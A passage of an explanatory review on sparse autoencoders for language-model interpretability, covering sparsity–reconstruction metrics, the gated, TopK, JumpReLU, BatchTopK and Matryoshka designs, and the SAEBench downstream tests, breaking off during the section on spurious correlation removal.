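# Whether sparsity–reconstruction frontiers predict the downstream usefulness of sparse autoencoders

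## What does the sparsity–reconstruction frontier measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models. They hope that each direction will represent one recognisable concept. Since 2023 they have proposed a series of SAE designs, and they support most of them with a chart of how well the design reconstructs the model's internal state for a given number of active directions. The best curve a design achieves on this chart is its sparsity–reconstruction frontier. A design with a better frontier may or may not produce a more useful SAE.

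### From neurons to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In some layers each number is the output of a single neuron, but interpreting the vector one neuron at a time works badly. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

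A likely cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, called a feature, spread over many neurons. The overlaps between features do little harm because only a few concepts are present at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation vector might be the sum of features such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

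An SAE is an attempt to get those parts back out of the sum. In the basic design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write down in its standard form, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $h$, and a decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $b_E$ and $b_D$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so most entries of $h$ can be exactly zero. Each entry of $h$ is one latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The number of latents is the SAE's width. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

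Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activities, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. The aim is to penalise the number of active latents, and the sum is a proxy for it. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out that this number is not a differentiable function, so training cannot optimise it directly. The columns of $W_D$ also need a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without reducing the number of active latents, by scaling the latents down and the directions up. Much of the later design work is about finding a better proxy.

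The SAE loss has no term for whether latents correspond to concepts. SAEs are trained in the hope that a faithful, sparse code will also have meaningful parts, and there is decent evidence that it does to some degree. Bricken and colleagues had a human annotator score neurons and latents for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent, judged at several activation strengths, scored 12, meaning the annotator had a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis. But this result compares SAEs with neurons, so it doesn't help in choosing between SAEs.

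### The two axes

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. For example, an SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40 represents each token with about 40 directions.

Reconstruction has several. Mean squared error (MSE) is the first term of the loss, averaged over many tokens. Its raw size depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by a baseline. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide by the error of always predicting the average activation. Explained variance is the same idea turned upside down, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, define it as

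$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

so that 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The choice of baseline matters more than it seems to. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two figures for the unexplained share of variance in public SAEs, one over the total variance and one corrected for massive activations, a few abnormally large values that swell the total. For an SAE with 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the unexplained share is 0.245 on the first count and 0.305 on the second. The listed SAEs for that layer all move by the same factor, about 1.25, so their order survives. At layer 6 the factor is only 1.06, and a comparison between the layers does shift.

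MSE treats an error in any direction alike, whereas the model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Hence a second kind of measure, which puts the reconstruction back into the model and looks at what happens to its predictions. The yardstick is cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations, and $H_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero. Then

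$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

An SAE with perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0. Computing the score requires running the whole language model, but the score measures the reconstruction as a whole, not individual latents.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5, zeroing one layer raises it to 12, and substituting an SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.7. Loss recovered is then (2.7 − 12)/(2.5 − 12) = 0.979. A second SAE that raises the loss only to 2.6, half as large an increase, scores 0.989. Zeroing the layer raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison, which makes large differences between SAEs look small. It does not change the order of SAEs on the same model and layer.

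Real figures have the same shape. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists results for SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, all of one design:

| L0 | MSE | Added next-token loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3.34 | 0.579 | 92.2% |
| 38 | 2.62 | 0.365 | 95.1% |
| 75 | 1.98 | 0.221 | 97.0% |
| 626 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 99.9% |

From the first row to the third, the damage to the model's predictions falls by more than 60 per cent, while loss recovered rises by less than five points.

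Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss. But a model would need only 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute to reach the loss that GPT-4 has with the SAE inserted. Bricken and colleagues had already reported recovering 79 per cent of the loss with the SAE they studied most and 94.5 per cent with a much wider one, and they warned readers to take such numbers with "a significant grain of salt".

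### Drawing the frontier

A single SAE is one point on the chart. To get a curve, researchers train the same design several times with different values of $\lambda$, or with different L0 targets if the design lets them set L0 directly. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses the usual layout, with L0 on the horizontal axis and MSE on the vertical, so the best SAEs are at the lower left. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 for each design.

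One design dominates another if it reconstructs at least as well at every L0 and better at some. Rajamanoharan and colleagues claimed this kind of advantage, usually called a Pareto improvement, for their new design over the basic one. The gap can be described as better reconstruction at the same sparsity or as a sparser code for the same reconstruction. Their headline claim used the second description, saying that the new design needs about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. Often neither design dominates because the curves cross, and which one is better then depends on the L0 that someone intends to use.

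Comparing SAEs at single points with different L0 can easily make a difference in sparsity look like a difference in design. In the table above, the SAE with an L0 of 75 scores two points higher on loss recovered than the one with an L0 of 38, only because it was trained with a smaller $\lambda$. If the two rows carried the names of different designs, a reader might credit the improvement to the design. This mistake is easy to make because most designs control L0 only indirectly and miss their targets by some margin. To avoid it, Gao and colleagues interpolated between trained SAEs to a common L0. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing a new method at several L0 values between 20 and 200 against directly comparable baselines, partly because many scores for what one can do with an SAE's latents also vary with L0.

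The frontier also depends on an SAE's width. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, going from 4,096 to 65,536 latents at an L0 of 19 cuts the added loss from 0.579 to 0.378 with no change of design. Gao and colleagues say that comparing MSE across widths is unfair, because a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck and reaches a low error more easily. Training compute matters too. The design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues takes up to 50 per cent more compute per training step, so they gave the basic SAEs 50 per cent more latents to compensate. Comparisons across papers often lack such matching. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that two modifications were each reported to give roughly a twofold gain in sparsity over the basic SAE, but that nobody has run a matched comparison of the two or tested whether the gains are additive.

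### Why the field settled on it

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so an SAE's dictionary can't be checked against them. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that could guide SAE training the way test loss guides ordinary machine learning, but wrote that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They tried a measure based on total information and dropped it because it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Instead, they used a combination of manual inspection, the share of tokens on which latents fire, reconstruction error, and toy models with known features.

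Of those, reconstruction error at a given L0 is the one that scales. It needs no labelled concepts or human judges, works on any text and any layer, and is close to what training already minimises. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tracked a range of scores while SAEs trained and found that none separated the SAEs as cleanly and stably as MSE did. This largely explains why people trust it, but a stable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Plotting frontiers also assumes that L0 is a free choice and that any reasonably low value is as good as another, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso dispute in *Sparse but Wrong*.

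### Perfect score, no explanation

An SAE's position on the frontier is not a complete measure of its usefulness. Gao and colleagues illustrated this in a footnote, and Karvonen and colleagues made the same argument a year later. An SAE with infinitely many latents and an L0 of 1 could have a separate latent for every activation vector the model could ever produce. Each token would then activate exactly one latent, which would reconstruct the vector without error. No SAE could score better on the frontier, since the reconstruction is perfect and no working code can be sparser.

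The dictionary is worthless as an explanation because it is only a lookup table. It returns the vector for "Canada" whole, without separating "country" from "North America", so nothing in it connects "Canada" with "France".

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that rotates the data onto new axes, is a degenerate case too, at the opposite corner of the chart. Karvonen and colleagues include it as a baseline. It also reconstructs perfectly if it keeps all its components, but its L0 is then about as large as the number of dimensions in the activation vector. This makes PCA easy to identify as degenerate on the sparsity axis, whereas the lookup table can't be identified as degenerate on either axis.

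This argument assumes infinite width. Real SAEs have thousands or millions of latents, far too few to memorise every vector, so they have to reuse latents across many tokens. The hope is that this reuse pushes the latents towards real features. The limiting case therefore shows that a good sparsity–reconstruction frontier doesn't guarantee real features, but whether the frontier misleads at the widths people train is a question for experiments.

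People who judge SAEs by their frontiers tend to conflate three claims that the experiments need to settle. The first is that if design A has a better frontier than design B, A's latents will also be better for detecting or removing a concept. The second is that within a single design, when more training or better settings improve reconstruction at a fixed L0, the latents improve too. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, because a design might have a flaw that doesn't affect reconstruction error and still get better with training.

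Karvonen and colleagues reject the last claim, that a good frontier is enough and an SAE that reconstructs well at a low L0 needs no further test before use. They call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient". The lookup table is a counterexample to the claim as a general principle, but how often, and how badly, the claim fails for SAEs of ordinary size remains open.

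## How do gated, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders differ?

Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs differ mainly in how they select which latents are active on a token. Their inventors argued for each one mainly by reporting a better sparsity–reconstruction frontier. Matryoshka SAEs came later and were designed for a different problem. Their inventors accepted a slightly worse frontier in exchange for latents they considered more useful.

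### Shrinkage and the gated SAE

Because the L1 penalty in the basic SAE charges for the size of every activation, activations come out too small, a fault called shrinkage. Take a single latent with a direction of length 1 whose correct activation is $a$. Training minimises

$$(a - h)^2 + \lambda h$$

and the minimum is at $h = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent that should have an activation of 1 gets 0.5. A perfect reconstruction was available, and the smaller activation doesn't make the code any sparser.

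Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage in real SAEs by asking how much one would have to rescale the reconstructions to minimise the error:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}/\gamma' - x\|_2^2$$

An unbiased SAE has $\gamma = 1$, and a value below 1 means shrinkage. One basic SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, had a $\gamma$ of 0.773, so its reconstructions needed to be 29 per cent larger to remove the bias.

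Their remedy starts from the fact that an encoder does two jobs. It detects which latents are active and estimates how strongly. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty, so a gated SAE splits the encoder in two:

$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_D) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$h = \mathbb{1}[\pi > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_D) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The first factor is a vector of ones and zeros that turns each latent on or off, and the second gives the sizes of the latents that are on. The symbol $\odot$ means that they are multiplied entry by entry. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is a rescaled copy of the corresponding row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, so the split adds only two parameters per latent.

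The gate is a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the jump, and gradient descent can't learn through it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore put the L1 penalty on the positive part of $\pi$ and add a third term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2$$

The third term requires the gate's values to give a decent reconstruction too. Without it, the penalty would be the only term acting on the gate's offsets $b_{\text{gate}}$, and would close every gate. This extra reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the gate's shrunken activations can't distort the dictionary. Unfreezing the decoder made the frontier worse.

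The results for layer 20 of Gemma-7B show the size of the gain from gating. The basic SAEs have 196,608 latents and the gated SAEs have 131,072, so that both take the same compute to train.

| Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Added next-token loss | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10.4 | 91.87% | 1.385 | 0.773 |
| Gated | 10.0 | 96.70% | 0.563 | 1.003 |
| Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.487 | 0.997 |
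| Basic | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.486 | 0.879 |
| Gated | 28.0 | 98.53% | 0.251 | 0.997 |

The gated SAE with 12.3 active latents (its L0) damages the model's predictions as much as the basic one with 27.8. At equal L0, the gated design does roughly half the damage. Some of the paper's other comparisons are less reliable. At layer 27, a gated SAE with an L0 of 54 recovered 90 per cent of the loss, while a basic one with an L0 of 63 recovered only 62 per cent. But only 3 per cent of the basic SAE's latents were still in use, against 34 per cent of the gated one's, so this looks more like a failed training run than a fair test of the basic design.

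Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of the gated SAEs' gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took trained basic SAEs, froze their directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the gated SAEs. In an appendix, they compared the dictionaries alone by replacing the encoders with a search algorithm that chose the active directions. The gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most sparsity levels, but the best basic dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 near 99, was comparable to the best gated one. So a good part of the frontier gain probably comes from choosing active latents better, and someone who wants the directions themselves gains less than the frontier suggests.

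The team also ran a blinded human study. Twelve raters looked at 342 randomly chosen latents from the open models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B and judged whether each latent's behaviour had an explanation, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The analysis paired gated and basic latents by model, layer, site and rater. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated latents scored 0.13 higher (90 per cent interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.060). The difference is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the team claims only that gated latents are at least comparable to basic ones.

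### TopK

Gao and colleagues removed the L1 penalty altogether. They revived an idea that Makhzani and Frey had published in 2013, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$h = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_E(x - b_D)\big)$$

The main loss is then just the squared reconstruction error. Nothing shrinks the activations, and L0 equals $k$ by construction. Setting L0 directly makes SAEs much easier to compare, because researchers no longer have to search for the $\lambda$ that gives the desired L0.

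In large SAEs, many latents stop activating during training and never recover, and TopK does not solve this by itself. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents were dead in this way. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a small auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both measures, only 7 per cent of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead.

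"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports TopK's frontier gain as curves, without a single summary number. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed better than the basic design at a given L0 and about as well as gated SAEs. Its lead over the basic design grew with the number of latents. TopK did even better on next-token loss, beating every other design tested on GPT-2 small, an early, small OpenAI model.

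They also tested for shrinkage by keeping each SAE's choice of active latents and searching for the activation sizes that would minimise the error. For the basic SAEs, the best sizes were larger on average than the ones the encoder had produced, but for TopK they showed no such bias. Again, the correction closed only part of the gap between the designs. Training a basic SAE with a weak penalty and then keeping only its largest activations was sometimes more efficient than training it with a stronger penalty. A basic SAE can therefore reach a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction after training, with no change to its directions, so the frontier does not depend on the dictionary alone.

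Gao and colleagues also compared TopK with the basic design on measures other than the frontier. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as sentiment and language identification, they found the single latent that best predicted the label, and TopK generally scored better. They also generated simple explanations of latents, written as short token patterns with wildcards, and checked how well these predicted when a latent fires. At the same width and similar L0, the explanations for TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall (the share of real activations predicted) and just over 0.9 times the precision of those for the basic design. They interpret this as a sign of fewer spurious activations. They call the classification measure "quite noisy", and the main text gives no significance test for either comparison.

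TopK has two weaknesses that later designs address. It forces every token to use exactly $k$ latents, however simple or complex the token is, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably suboptimal. It also overfits to $k$, so reconstruction gets worse if many more latents are allowed to be active after training. Adding a second loss with a larger budget, as in $\mathcal{L}(k) + \mathcal{L}(4k)/8$, fixed this but slightly increased the error at $k$ itself.

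### JumpReLU

In a ReLU autoencoder, the same cutoff determines whether a latent fires and is subtracted from the encoder's value to give the activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrated why this is a problem with a toy case in which the encoder's value for a latent is spread around 2 when the concept is present, and around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, when it is absent. With a cutoff at 0, the latent fires on half of the tokens without the concept. Raising the cutoff to 1 reduces this to about 16 per cent, but it also shrinks a typical real activation from 2 to 1.

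The JumpReLU function avoids the conflict by setting everything below a threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaving everything above it unchanged:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. In the toy case, a threshold of 1 screens out most of the noise, and an activation of 2 stays 2. A gated SAE with its shared weights is mathematically the same thing, so the new element in a JumpReLU SAE is the training. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a separate threshold for each latent and penalise L0 itself:

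$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(\pi_i - \theta_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the encoder's value for latent $i$ before the threshold. The sum counts active latents, so the loss does not shrink their activations, and it needs no auxiliary term.

The difficulty is that $\theta_i$ appears only inside step functions. For any one token, moving the threshold by a tiny amount almost always changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because a higher threshold switches the latent off on a few more of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of this average:

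$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction. $I_i$ is the reconstruction error that a borderline activation saves, $\lambda$ is the price of keeping it, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens at the border. If borderline activations are worth more than their price, the threshold falls and lets more of them in. If they are worth less, it rises.

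A training batch contains practically no tokens exactly at the threshold, so the method uses those in a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around it:

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} \big(I_i(x_\alpha) - \lambda\big)\, K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

In the simplest version, $K$ is 1 inside the window and 0 outside. The estimate is noisy if the window is narrow and biased if it is wide; the team chose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for normalised activations. In code, they run the SAE with the true step function but use an artificial slope near the jump when computing gradients. They prove that this method, called a straight-through estimator, gives exactly the estimate above. The other parameters get no gradient from the L0 penalty, so they learn only to reconstruct.

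The team trained SAEs with 131,000 latents at nine sites in Gemma 2 9B and plotted the added next-token loss against L0. JumpReLU consistently beat gated SAEs and matched or slightly beat TopK. The team again reported the results only as curves, without a summary number, and called the design "a mild improvement". JumpReLU also trains faster, because it avoids the sorting in TopK and the second reconstruction in gated SAEs.

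Two interpretability studies accompanied the curves. In the first, five people rated whether each of 405 latents, 135 per design, was mostly about one thing, answering yes, maybe or no. The latents came from 81 SAEs, and the raters did not choose which ones they saw. The ratings were distributed similarly for JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs, but samples of this size could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. In the second, automated study, the language model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 latents per SAE and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, but it varied much more between latents of the same design than between the designs' averages. The test was also easy, because Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same texts it had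 used to write the explanations.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10 per cent of tokens than gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06 per cent of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. However, the JumpReLU paper suggests in a footnote that a loss that discouraged them might push JumpReLU's frontier back towards the gated one. If so, part of the frontier gain depends on latents that tend to be hard to interpret. The paper also acknowledges that it is unclear how well its interpretability measures track what makes an SAE useful downstream.

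### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) modified TopK to let the number of active latents vary between tokens while keeping direct control of L0. During training, the SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. With the paper's batches of 4,096 tokens and $k = 32$, that is 131,072 activations, which can be spread unevenly across the tokens. In a trained SAE, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. Many of the tokens with the fewest active latents were the marker that opens a text, which carries little information.

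A user can't let the code for one token depend on whatever else is in the batch. After training, the SAE therefore uses a single threshold for all latents, estimated as the average over batches of the smallest activation that survived:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{h_{ij}(X) : h_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

In use, then, a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold.

On GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK at the L0 values tested (16, 32 and 64), and it also did less damage to next-token predictions. Against JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had the lower squared error at every L0, but JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions at 32 and 64. The ranking of these two therefore depends on whether fidelity is measured by squared error or by damage to predictions, even before their latents are tested on downstream tasks.

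Bussmann and colleagues also criticised the earlier JumpReLU evaluation for comparing SAEs with significantly different L0 values, because it used whichever trained SAE came closest to a target L0. Their own paper has no interpretability or task evidence. They expected their SAE's latents to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are similar, which is plausible.

### Matryoshka SAEs

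In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) were concerned that general latents tend to break up as SAEs get wider, a problem that none of these designs addresses. In feature absorption, for example, a latent for female names may stop firing on "Lily" once a separate "Lily" latent exists. A general punctuation latent may also be replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Neither change necessarily worsens reconstruction at a given L0, so a sparsity–reconstruction frontier can miss both.

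A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains several nested dictionaries at once, like the Russian dolls of its name. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a set of sizes, and let $h_{1:m}$ and $W_{D,1:m}$ be the first $m$ latents and their directions. The loss is a sum of reconstruction errors, one per size:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\|x - (W_{D,1:m}\, h_{1:m} + b_D)\big\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

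The last term is TopK's auxiliary loss for dead latents. The main experiment used nested dictionary sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents are used in all five reconstructions and are the only ones used in the smallest, which favours general concepts. The last 34,816 are used only in the full reconstruction, so they can specialise. The design adds the nested loss to BatchTopK, which enforces sparsity and is applied once to the whole dictionary. With a single size, the method is the same as BatchTopK.

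Bussmann and colleagues compared the Matryoshka SAE with six other designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same training data and hyperparameters. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance and BatchTopK explained 72 per cent. The Matryoshka SAE's disadvantage in next-token loss largely disappeared at higher L0. The researchers expected some loss of fidelity because an ordinary SAE improves its score partly by splitting and absorbing general latents.

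The differences in the latents were much larger. On a test with first letters of words, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 at an L0 of 40, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed an average of one latent to represent "starts with this letter", while BatchTopK needed three. It also beat all six designs at removing an unwanted bias from a classifier and at disrupting one concept without disturbing others. In classification from a single latent, it beat BatchTopK at every L0 and all the designs at low L0. However, the Matryoshka SAE scored about the same as BatchTopK when GPT-4o mini judged explanations of 1,000 latents.

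Bussmann and colleagues call the advantage in removing and isolating concepts significant, but they report no statistical test, and no humans rated the latents. The downstream scores came from SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, and two of its authors also worked on the Matryoshka paper. On a small model trained on chess games, where researchers can check latents against the state of the board, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other SAEs, and slightly worse when L0 exceeded 150.

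The most direct evidence on the frontier comes from variants of the Matryoshka design, which the team trained on fewer tokens. Giving less weight to the small dictionaries and more to the full one improved next-token loss to BatchTopK's level, but made absorption and bias removal worse. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five had the same effect. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but the automated interpretability score and the loss recovered both fell considerably. All three variants show a trade-off between fidelity and avoiding absorption. Each variant changed only one setting, so this is harder to dismiss than a comparison between separately developed designs. But the interpretability score fell together with fidelity, so the trade-off doesn't hold for every measure of the latents. The team chose five dictionaries as a compromise.

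### The designs side by side

| Design | How it enforces sparsity | Frontier claim | Other evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | L1 penalty on a separate gate | About half the basic design's L0 for equal loss recovered | Human ratings slightly higher than basic, not significant (p = 0.060) |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest activations per token | Better than basic; similar to gated on squared error | Better than basic on 61 probe tasks; explanations with higher recall |
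| JumpReLU | Learned threshold per latent, L0 penalty | Better than gated; equal to or slightly better than TopK | Human ratings similar to gated and TopK |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations per batch | Better than TopK; mixed against JumpReLU | None |
| Matryoshka | BatchTopK, with a loss for each nested dictionary | Slightly worse than BatchTopK | Much less absorption; better concept removal; no significance test |

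The 2024 designs' methods of choosing latents remain in use. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses TopK because it is easier to train and reconstructs better than the basic design. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains every SAE with BatchTopK and applies a fixed threshold after training. Both take their reasons or method directly from the original papers, and neither uses an L1 penalty in this part of the design.

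Matryoshka training has become a starting point for further work. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) extends the original Matryoshka code to test a rival design, the Matching Pursuit SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on the nested loss but notes that, even with this loss, two training runs, or two SAEs with different L0, may not arrive at the same useful latents.

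## How is downstream usefulness tested?

Most downstream comparisons of SAE designs use SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues. Besides loss recovered, it has seven tests, each of which turns a different hoped-for property of the latents into a number:

| Test | Procedure | What scores well |
|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing | Predict a label from one or a few latents | One latent per concept |
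| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Zero a few latents to remove a classifier's bias | A concept captured completely in a few latents that carry little else |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zero one class's latents and check the classifiers for every class | The same, for several related concepts |
| Unlearning | Push biology latents to negative values | Lost biology knowledge without side effects |
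| RAVEL | Copy latents from one entity to another | Changing one fact and leaving related facts alone |
| Absorption score | Check which latents carry a word's first letter | General latents that fire whenever they should |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe latents | Latents with descriptions that predict when they fire |

Karvonen and colleagues consider most of these tasks relevant to practical problems, but class k-sparse probing and the absorption score as diagnostic. Someone who needs a good classifier wouldn't restrict it to one latent, but the restriction reveals whether the SAE has a latent for the concept. They don't combine the scores into one number, because users care about different properties and any weighting would be arbitrary.

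### k-sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restricted probes to a handful of neurons in order to find the neurons that respond to particular contexts. Gao and colleagues later applied the idea to latents. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. (A later addition to the benchmark uses 113 datasets.)

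Take the task of recognising biographies of nurses. The procedure is:

1. Run 4,000 training texts, each cut to 128 tokens, through the language model and the SAE.
2. Average each latent's activation over the tokens of a text, which is called mean pooling. Each text now has one number per latent, $\bar{h}_i$.
3. For each latent, compute the difference in means between the two groups of texts,

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[\bar{h}_i \mid \text{nurse}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar{h}_i \mid \text{not nurse}]$$

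and keep the $k$ latents with the largest difference.

4. Fit a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those $k$ numbers and measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

Gurnee and colleagues found that choosing by difference in means does about as well as more complicated methods. Karvonen and colleagues run the test with $k$ = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on $k = 1$, where the classifier can do little more than learn a cutoff for a single latent. An SAE that has split "nurse" among several latents may do badly at $k = 1$ and well at $k = 5$.

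Probing raw entries of the activation vector instead of latents gives an accuracy of 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. On the same layer, Chanin measured 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five for a public JumpReLU SAE with 65,000 latents.

Probing uses only the encoder. A latent that tracks nurse biographies perfectly would get the same probing score even if a dozen other latents carried the same information. Testing whether a few latents hold all of a concept requires removing them and checking how much information about the concept remains.

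### From SHIFT to spurious correlation removal

SCR comes from SHIFT, a debiasing method that Marks, Rager and colleagues designed in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) for cases where the training labels can't separate the intended signal from an unwanted one. They trained a linear classifier on activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of profession and gender, the classifier got the profession right 61.9 per cent of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time.

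Marks and colleagues then found 67 latents that contributed to the classifier's answers. They inspected each by hand, looking at the text it fired on and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Setting those 55 to zero raised accuracy on profession to 88.5 per cent and lowered the match with gender to 54.0 per cent, where chance is 50. After retraining on the same biased data, the classifier reached 93.1 per cent on profession, as good as one trained on balanced data (93.0 per cent).

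Inspecting latents by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, first replaced the human with a language model and then found that they could do without a judge. Instead, they train a second probe to predict gender and give each latent an attribution score:

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot p)\,(\bar{h}_i^{+} - \bar{h}_i^{-})$$

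Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $p$ is the vector of the probe's weights, and the bracket is the latent's mean activation on one gender's biographies minus its mean on the other's. A latent gets a large score if it moves the probe's output along its direction and is much more active for one gender. The test zeroes the $n$ latents with the largest absolute scores. SCR scores with and without the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81, and SAEBench omits the filter.

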